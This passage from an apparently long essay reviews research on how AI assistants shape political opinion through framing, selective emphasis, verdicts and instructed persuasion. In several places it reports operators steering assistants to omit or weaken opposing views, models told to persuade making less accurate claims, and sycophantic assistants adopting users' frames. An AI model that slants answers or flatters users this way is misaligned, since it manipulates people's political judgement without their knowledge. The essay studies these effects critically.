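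Most of the persuasion therefore survived, whereas Druckman's frames had no effect when they came from a distrusted source. The comparison is loose because the *National Enquirer* had built its reputation over decades, while ChatGPT was criticized in only a few paragraphs. The outcomes also differ, since a new belief about whether rent control works changes a value in the weighted sum, while Druckman's frames mainly changed the weights.

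The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by prompting people to argue back. People who read the strongest version wrote more and argued more, according to a language model that compared the conversations in pairs. They seemed to engage with the arguments rather than dismiss them out of hand. This kind of resistance may be harder against emphasis, because an answer that dwells on rents makes no obvious claim to rebut. But Druckman's participants resisted a distrusted newspaper's emphasis without anyone to argue with.

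A warning also doesn't reliably show whether an answer is slanted. Using only true facts, the researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. Both warnings worked, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. In this experiment, distrust made people less likely to adopt the view of most economists. A politician could use the same method to make voters ignore an accurate answer.

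Distrust protects more people when more users feel it. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, and most participants who had seen no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. If four in ten users believed this, and the belief reduced an answer's effect on them by 28%, the average effect across all users would fall by only 11%.

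Surveys of general trust in AI may reveal little about whether people would discount a particular political answer. The strongest warning lowered people's trust in chatbots to give reliable information by only 0.10 standard deviations, and it worked about equally well whether or not they had trusted chatbots beforehand. Recognising a bias may not protect people from it either. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, those who recognised it shifted about as much as those who didn't.

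### Labels and disclosure

Authorship labels are a milder way to make readers cautious. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on summaries of the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests, apparently with the same participants as the later study of opinions. Half the participants were told whether a person or an AI had written what they were about to read. Participants then answered three factual questions about each event.

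People who read GPT-4o's default summaries answered more questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia's, by about half a standard deviation. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also outperformed Wikipedia readers. Labeling the source made no significant difference, and if anything the people who saw the label did slightly better. Readers evidently learn the facts selected for a slanted answer just as well when they know where it came from. But the quiz measured recall straight after the reading, so a label could still have affected how much importance people gave the facts.

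Disclosure after reading also had little effect. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite an article about American disaster relief in four versions, combining neutral or emotional language with one or several perspectives. After 180 people had each read and rated one version, the researchers told them that an AI had modified it, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and ratings of bias did not reliably change. (The abstract describes the change in trust as an improvement, but the results section reports a fall.) Participants saw the original at the same time as the disclosure, so comparing the two texts could have caused the drop.

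The ratings from before the disclosure are more worrying. The version that used neutral language and left out opposing views scored 5.02 for bias, while a separate group rated the original 5.00. Each group had only 45 people, enough to detect fairly large differences but not small ones. Still, the result fits the evidence that readers seldom notice omissions, and suggests that a calm tone may make omissions harder to notice.

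Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that an AI will write the answer, so an AI label there adds no information. A label would be more useful if it gave the direction or source of a slant. The property website from earlier, for example, could disclose that it had told its assistant to mention new housing supply. The resident would then have a specific reason to look for what the answer plays down, much as the partisan warnings, unlike the general notice, gave people a reason to argue.

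### Why knowledge can help or hurt

Knowledge can make a frame either less or more effective. A resident who has followed the housing debate for years probably has a firm opinion, and one more answer about rents is unlikely to change it. But she will also see at once why a new argument about teachers' housing costs matters, while someone who knows nothing about the bill may miss the point.

Studies disagree on whether knowledge weakens framing effects. In a 2001 study of handgun laws, Donald Haider-Markel and Mark Joslyn found stronger effects among less informed people. Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and Rosalee Clawson found the opposite in their 1997 research on the psychology of framing, and argued that frames work by activating considerations that people already have in memory. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson proposed a way to reconcile these results. Informed people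 tend to have firmer opinions, so a researcher who does not account for prior opinions will confuse the effect of knowledge with the effect of firm opinions. When Druckman and Nelson accounted for prior opinions, the more knowledgeable participants were more susceptible to framing.

The political scientist John Zaller described a similar tension in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes someone's opinion only if they take it in and then accept it. People who know more are more likely to take in a message but less likely to accept it. The table uses invented probabilities to show how an assistant might change the balance between these two effects.

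| Reader's knowledge | Takes in a news frame | Accepts it if she takes it in | Changed by the news | Changed by an assistant that 90% understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% | 72% |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 54% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 18% |

News coverage most easily influences people with moderate knowledge. An assistant can explain an unfamiliar connection in simpler words, and users can ask again if they are still confused. If this helps everyone understand as well as experts do, the least informed users become the easiest to influence, because they have the least reason to reject what they now understand.

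The evidence for this shift is indirect. Karell and colleagues found that AI summaries improved recall at every level of education and digital literacy, and their measurements suggest that the AI texts were easier to read than Wikipedia's. But people can remember a fact without seeing why it matters. The experiment on ranked-choice voting offers more direct evidence, since people who already knew about the topic were less susceptible to slanted AI search results. In the ChatGPT experiment, people's self-reported knowledge of the topic did not change how well the warnings worked, but this doesn't show whether informed people were harder to persuade.

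Knowing the subject probably protects readers better than knowing about AI, because someone who knows only how language models work might suspect that an answer leaves something out but not know what.

### Strong and weak frames in competition

Most early framing experiments gave each participant only one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when frames compete in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Their two issues were a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Participants read one or more frames on the same side, frames on both sides, or none.

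The researchers ran a pretest to find out which arguments people considered effective. For the growth proposal, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour and higher housing costs were a strong argument against. Building a sense of community was a weak argument in favour. The weak argument against was that ordinary voters might not be competent to decide such a complicated matter.

A frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. A strong frame moved opinion after one exposure, while a weak one had little effect even when people saw it twice. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out, leaving opinions near those of people who had read no frame. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong frame's side, and the weak frame sometimes pushed people further in that direction.

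These results show that an answer can include both sides and still steer the reader. Suppose an assistant says that the housing bill would lower rents, and the only objection it mentions is that some residents dislike tall buildings. A coder would record arguments on both sides, and the Washington Post's test would classify the answer as balanced. But the resident might favour the bill more than if she had read only about rents, because the weak objection suggests that the bill's opponents have no better argument.

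An auditor could check for this by asking opponents of the bill to name their best arguments, then looking for those arguments in the answers. Counting arguments would not reveal the problem. "Strong" in these experiments meant effective with the public, not necessarily true or relevant. A misleading objection can be strong, so an assistant that tried to match every strong frame with another might have to repeat claims it should leave out.

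Readers must also take in the opposing frame for it to weaken the effect. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one-sided AI summaries changed readers' attitudes even though the opposing considerations were on the same page.

### Order, delay and decay

In a campaign, opposing messages often arrive days or weeks apart. Chong and Druckman found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When people received the messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

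Suppose an assistant's answer that focuses on rent moves a resident one point towards the bill, a leaflet about traffic moves her one point away from it, and each effect halves every week. These numbers are invented, but they show how timing can change the result. The effects cancel out if she reads both on the same day, but if she reads the leaflet a week after the answer, she is then half a point less favourable to the bill than she was at the start.

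| When she reads the leaflet | Left from the answer | Effect of the leaflet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| A week later | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Two weeks later | +0.25 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

An assistant may have an advantage here because people can consult it just before they decide. A resident who asks about the bill on her way to a public meeting gets the assistant's emphasis last, after a month of news and leaflets. But Chong and Druckman also found that people who evaluated information deliberately as they received it held on to their earlier opinions and gave more weight to the first messages. People who bother to question an assistant may be more like this group, in which case the source they consulted first would matter more.

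Framing effects lasted longer in some studies than in others. Druckman and Nelson found that the effects of a newspaper article about campaign finance had disappeared ten days later. In Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese's *Getting Real* (2011), a news frame still had an effect after two weeks, and the effect lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge. The experiments on warnings and historical summaries measured outcomes immediately, so they cannot show how quickly an assistant's influence fades.

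Distrust can also fade with time. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that people initially discounted arguments from an untrustworthy source but agreed with them more four weeks later. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and a common explanation is that people still remember the argument but connect it less strongly with its source. A warning that an assistant is biased could therefore protect users less a month after they read an answer than on the day they read it.

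Repeated use works against decay. If a user retains a fraction r of an effect from one week to the next and gets another answer with the same lean e each week, the total levels off at

e / (1 − r)

The total is twice the effect of a single answer when r is 0.5, and ten times the effect when r is 0.9. Whether a small lean matters therefore depends heavily on r, which researchers have not yet measured for assistants.

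### Who supplies the other side in a private chat

Druckman (2001) argued in *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects* that most experiments on equivalence framing exaggerated its effects because participants made decisions isolated from social contact and context. His criticism was fair for studies of politics as people then encountered it, but a user in a private chat is in much the same position as those participants. She reads one account alone and may form an opinion before she talks to anyone.

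Conversation with people who have seen a different frame can remove a framing effect. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or the power of special interests. Some then discussed it in small groups. The framing effect disappeared in groups whose members had read different articles, but persisted in groups whose members had all read the same frame.

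Discussing an answer with the assistant that wrote it may resemble a discussion among people who all read the same article, because the assistant is also the source of the frame. The assistant could still supply the opposing view, and many do so by default. This is the most convenient protection because it reaches users who would never look for another opinion and shows them both frames at the same time, when the frames are most likely to cancel out. But an operator who wants to steer users can instruct the assistant to omit the opposing frame or include only a weak one.

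Users can supply a counterframe themselves, as some people did when they argued with ChatGPT about economics, but only if they already know one. An assistant that tends to agree with its users might then adopt their frame in place of its own, and they wouldn't learn whether their objection was any good.

A second assistant would help if it emphasised different considerations. On abortion, for example, Timoneda found that systems varied widely in whether they answered and whom they agreed with. But Röttger and colleagues found similar leanings across several families of models on many political issues, so a second answer might repeat the frame of the first. The experiments on slanted assistants described so far gave each participant a single slant, so they don't show whether the effects of two rival assistants would cancel out. Researchers could test this by giving people answers from two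 models with opposite leans, either together or a week apart, and comparing their opinions with those of people who read neither.

News, neighbours and political opponents are harder for an assistant's operator to control, but they cannot reply to an answer they haven't seen. The tenants' association can write to the editor when a newspaper slants its coverage of the housing bill. It may never find out if an assistant does the same in thousands of private chats, and its leaflet might then answer an argument that few users have read.

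### The limits that survive

Distrust, knowledge and opposing frames also limit the effect of an assistant's answers, but whoever controls the assistant can weaken each limit. The assistant can gain trust by agreeing with the user, make up for a lack of background knowledge by explaining its frame well, and meet a demand for balance with a weak objection. Someone who already distrusts the assistant, knows the subject and discusses it with people who disagree is fairly well protected. People have the most reason to ask about unfamiliar subjects, where these protections are probably weakest.

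Outside disagreement appears to be the most reliable limit, because strong opposing frames cancelled each other out in experiments, and readers don't have to detect a bias or distrust accurate answers for this to work. But opponents have to know what answers the assistant gives. If a developer published its assistant's typical answers to common questions about the housing bill, the tenants' association could read them and reply before the vote.

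## Assistants that state conclusions

Cohen thought the press was good at telling readers what to think about but often failed at telling them what to think. This limit on media influence may not apply to assistants. A resident can ask an assistant whether the housing bill is better than the current law. If it answers "yes", it has told her what to think at her request.

### Cohen's limit on television

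The limit was doubtful even for news. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, studied 80 policy questions that American pollsters had asked twice in identical words, about three months apart on average. For each question, coders read summaries of the television network news from two months before the first poll up to the second. Whenever someone in a story took a side, the coders scored that position from −2 (clearly against the policy) to +2 (clearly in favour). The researchers added up the scores for each type of speaker and estimated

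O₂ = a + bO₁ + Σ cₛNₛ + error

where O₁ and O₂ are the percentages who supported the policy in the two polls, Nₛ is the total score for speakers of type s, and cₛ is the change in support that goes with one point of that score. (The full equation has separate terms for news before the first poll, whose effects were partly wearing off.)

News from all speakers combined had little effect between the polls, but the effect differed greatly by type of speaker.

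| Who took a side in the news | Change in support per point, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Commentators and reporters | +4.3 |
| Experts | +3.4 |
| The president | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Interest groups | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Courts | −2.0 |

One mildly favourable story about an expert was associated with as much opinion change as 11 such stories about the president. The news explained 57% of the variation in opinion change, or 41% after adjusting for the number of variables. The adjustment matters because the equation had 21 predictors for only 80 questions.

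Page and colleagues doubted that commentators had so much influence on their own. A commentator's view might reflect a consensus among politicians and journalists, or a slant in the rest of the network's coverage. The result for experts is easier to believe, and some cases support it. Between June and November 1979, for example, support for the SALT II arms treaty fell by 19% while retired generals and arms specialists criticised it on the news.

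So Cohen's limit seems to fit the press as a whole better than the most trusted people in it. Users who don't think an assistant is biased against them may treat it more like an expert than a politician, and the limit would then be weak for assistants too.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose the resident asks, "Should I support the housing bill?" An assistant could give her any of these answers.

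| Kind of answer | Example | What it changes in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| List of considerations | "It would lower rents, bring more traffic and push out some existing tenants." | Which terms are in the sum |
| Weighed summary | "It would bring traffic and push out some tenants, but lower rents matter more for most people." | The weights, wᵢ |
| Verdict | "Yes, I'd support it." | The total, A |

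A list can change the weights as well, through its order and length. It can also change a value if the resident learns something new about one of the effects. But only the verdict bypasses the considerations. To include it, the model needs another term:

A′ = (1 − t)A + tR

Here A is the judgement she would reach by herself, R is how strongly the assistant recommends the bill, and t is how much she relies on its advice. If she is undecided (A = 0), R = +3 and t = 0.2, her judgement after hearing the recommendation is +0.6. She still believes the same things about rents, traffic and tenants, and gives them the same weights.

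This makes her new opinion harder to revise. If she had formed it by weighing considerations and a neighbour then convinced her that traffic would double, she could adjust it. If the assistant gave her only a verdict, she doesn't know whether it had already allowed for the traffic. But she can easily see that the assistant has taken a side and can decide to ignore it, whereas she may not notice that a list of considerations was mostly about rents.

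### Systems told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion test persuasion in the strict sense. The researchers told the models which side to take, so the results show what a campaign or government could do with an assistant but provide little evidence about default answers.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, randomly assigning people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They found significant effects on candidate preference (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, and that support for its candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a scale from 0 to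 100. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, though a point on a support scale isn't the same as a point of the vote. The model's effect reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, where people probably had less settled opinions than about Donald Trump. The model was also more persuasive when it discussed a candidate's policies than when it discussed personality. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which may have made them more cautious than ordinary users.

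*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examines what makes a model persuasive. The study involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did significantly worse than having no particular strategy. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

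On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The claims did not all have to be true, but falsehood did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." However, the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise.

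The June 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain discussed a policy in writing with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

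| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

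The weighted sum gives some idea of why more claims would help, and why each would add less than the one before. Suppose a resident has three considerations that average zero, and a persuader adds k new ones in favour of the bill, each worth +2. If she gives them all equal weight, her judgement is

A = 2k / (3 + k)

which is 0.5 after one claim, 1.6 after 12 and 1.85 after 37. Real participants would forget some claims and reject others. The researchers themselves could not tell whether each claim contributed a little, whether more claims made it likelier that one would appeal to the listener, or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case.

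These findings complicate Cohen's distinction. The models were telling people what to think, but they succeeded largely by supplying considerations on one side. A slanted list also does this, though a default answer usually contains far fewer claims and includes some from the other side.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, while AI increased it by 21p. AI can therefore affect small, real decisions as well as survey answers.

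### People who only wanted information

One experiment comes closer to ordinary use. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly assigned participants either to spend at least three minutes with a chatbot before answering or to answer without one. Participants were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model behind the chatbot if they had used it first. The effect was about 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing.

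The researchers had separately asked each model to answer as if it were a voter, to determine its position. Participants did not see those answers. They asked the chatbot what it thought in only 3.5% of their messages and asked for information in about two-thirds. Most of the effect therefore probably came from the considerations in the chatbots' answers rather than from stated opinions, though a chatbot could have volunteered one.

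The 5 points better reflect what a strongly leaning model can do than the effect of a typical answer, because the researchers chose models with extreme positions on the topic. Such models weren't hard to find. Aldahoul and colleagues tested 31 models and found that many seemed moderate only because their extreme positions cancelled out. Mistral Nemo, for instance, was strongly liberal on health care and immigration but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. An audit that averaged its positions would reveal little about how it might affect someone who asked about guns.

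The design also doesn't rule out that some people would have moved the same way after spending as long with a search engine. Participants without a chatbot answered in a median of 16 seconds, while those with one took almost four minutes.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose, and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20.

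Researching the topics also made both groups somewhat more progressive in their political opinions, again to a similar extent. This is good evidence that a change of opinion after a chat doesn't by itself show that the assistant steered anyone. The facts might favour one side on these topics, or search results and chatbots might lean the same way. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

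In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no difference from the standard version. This seems to contradict the much larger experiments on persuasion, but the task was different. Participants were looking up facts, and the researchers told the persuasive model to support a randomly chosen view. The main test asked whether beliefs became more accurate, so shifts toward and away from the truth could have cancelled out.

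A gain in knowledge is a benefit, and it is evidence against the idea that chatbots generally misinform voters. But it is weak evidence about what chatbots emphasize, since people also learned facts well from GPT-4o's slanted historical summaries.

### How often assistants give a verdict

Chatbots sometimes answer people who ask them how to vote. In the Yale observations, they did so mostly after users had described their views.

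A recommendation of this kind is partly the user's own work, because she supplies her positions and the assistant looks for the candidate who fits them best. In the weighted sum, she provides some of the values and perhaps the weights, and the assistant does the addition. The assistant can still make mistakes or fill in weights that she left out.

In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested how well chatbots match voters with parties, using models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. *Researchers* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's summary of their analysis, describes the tests. The researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to a voting-advice questionnaire, then asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never put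 the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

This is a poor result for a matching tool, since some of the invented voters presumably had the views of those parties' own candidates. The models' own answers placed them in the centre or to the left of it, but a leftward lean alone doesn't explain the result, because Liberal Alliance is on the economic right. The Dutch data protection authority similarly found that chatbots kept recommending one party on the left and one on the radical right. Models may have more information about parties with distinctive positions, though neither audit tested this.

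Developers' published rules discourage verdicts on contested political questions. In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for an objective point of view by default. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI also tells models not to steer users through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to provide balanced information and generally not to volunteer political opinions, much like a professional who deals with the public.

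A company can check fairly easily whether its assistant endorses candidates, but a rule against selective emphasis is much harder to enforce. In the Washington Post's test, most of GPT-5.5's short answers were one-sided, even though OpenAI's rules had addressed selective emphasis the year before. Someone also has to decide which questions count as contested. If a developer decides that economists have settled the rent control debate, its assistant may give a verdict on rent control but only list considerations on the housing bill.

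### Reach and willing exposure

Many researchers think that these effects matter less outside an experiment, because persuasion works only on people who encounter it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness. The conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they paid the participants. Few people would spend that long discussing a policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds.

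The total effect on public opinion depends on reach. If a conversation moved opinion by 5 points, always in the same direction, among the 8% of US adults in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information, the average adult would move by 0.4 points. An advertisement that reached 80% of adults would have the same total effect if it moved each of them by half a point.

The effects also fade. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If the AI's effect in the example faded by the same proportion, its 0.4 points would shrink to less than 0.1, so a campaign would do better to reach voters shortly before they vote.

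This argument applies most strongly to a campaign that has to find an audience for its chatbot, and less to a general assistant, whose users already come to it with their own questions. Participants in the information-seeking experiment shifted their views after less than four minutes, though the researchers required them to spend three. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but stayed for an average of seven. A person can also return to the same assistant many times.

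### Advice or emphasis

If assistants can tell people what to think, perhaps researchers should study them as sources of persuasion or advice and apply agenda-setting theory only to the news. This argument is good when a user asks for a verdict and gets one. Agenda-setting theory is about the salience of issues, so it cannot explain how much she relies on a recommendation or whether it suits her. Research on experts and financial advisers would be a better guide because it deals with trust, competence and conflicts of interest.

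The opposing view is that emphasis matters most when assistants decline to give a verdict, as they do on many political questions. A resident who asks about the housing bill and gets a list has to reach her own conclusion, mostly from that list. She may also trust her conclusion more because nobody told her to reach it.

The evidence currently favors the second view for politics. Developers ask their models to avoid unrequested opinions, most people in the information-seeking experiment never asked for one, and even the models told to persuade did best when they supplied facts. The first view probably fits other subjects better. Someone who asks which of two phones to buy usually wants a verdict, and an assistant has little reason to withhold it. The first view could also come to fit politics better, since recommendations were common once users had described their views.

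No published experiment seems to have directly compared the three kinds of answer. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about a bill, then randomly vary whether the answer ends there, adds a statement about which facts matter most, or adds a recommendation. Half of each group would get a version that leans towards the bill and half a version that leans against it. If a recommendation changed people's opinions without changing their beliefs or how much weight they gave each fact, it would be working as advice. If answers that only listed facts had nearly as much effect, a rule against verdicts would do little to prevent assistants from steering opinions.

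Such a rule could even make a slant harder to see. If an assistant answers "I'd support it, mainly because of rents", a tenant near the station knows which side it takes and why, and can reply that she is more worried about losing her home. If it makes the same points about rents but declines to take a side, she may think it has no preference.
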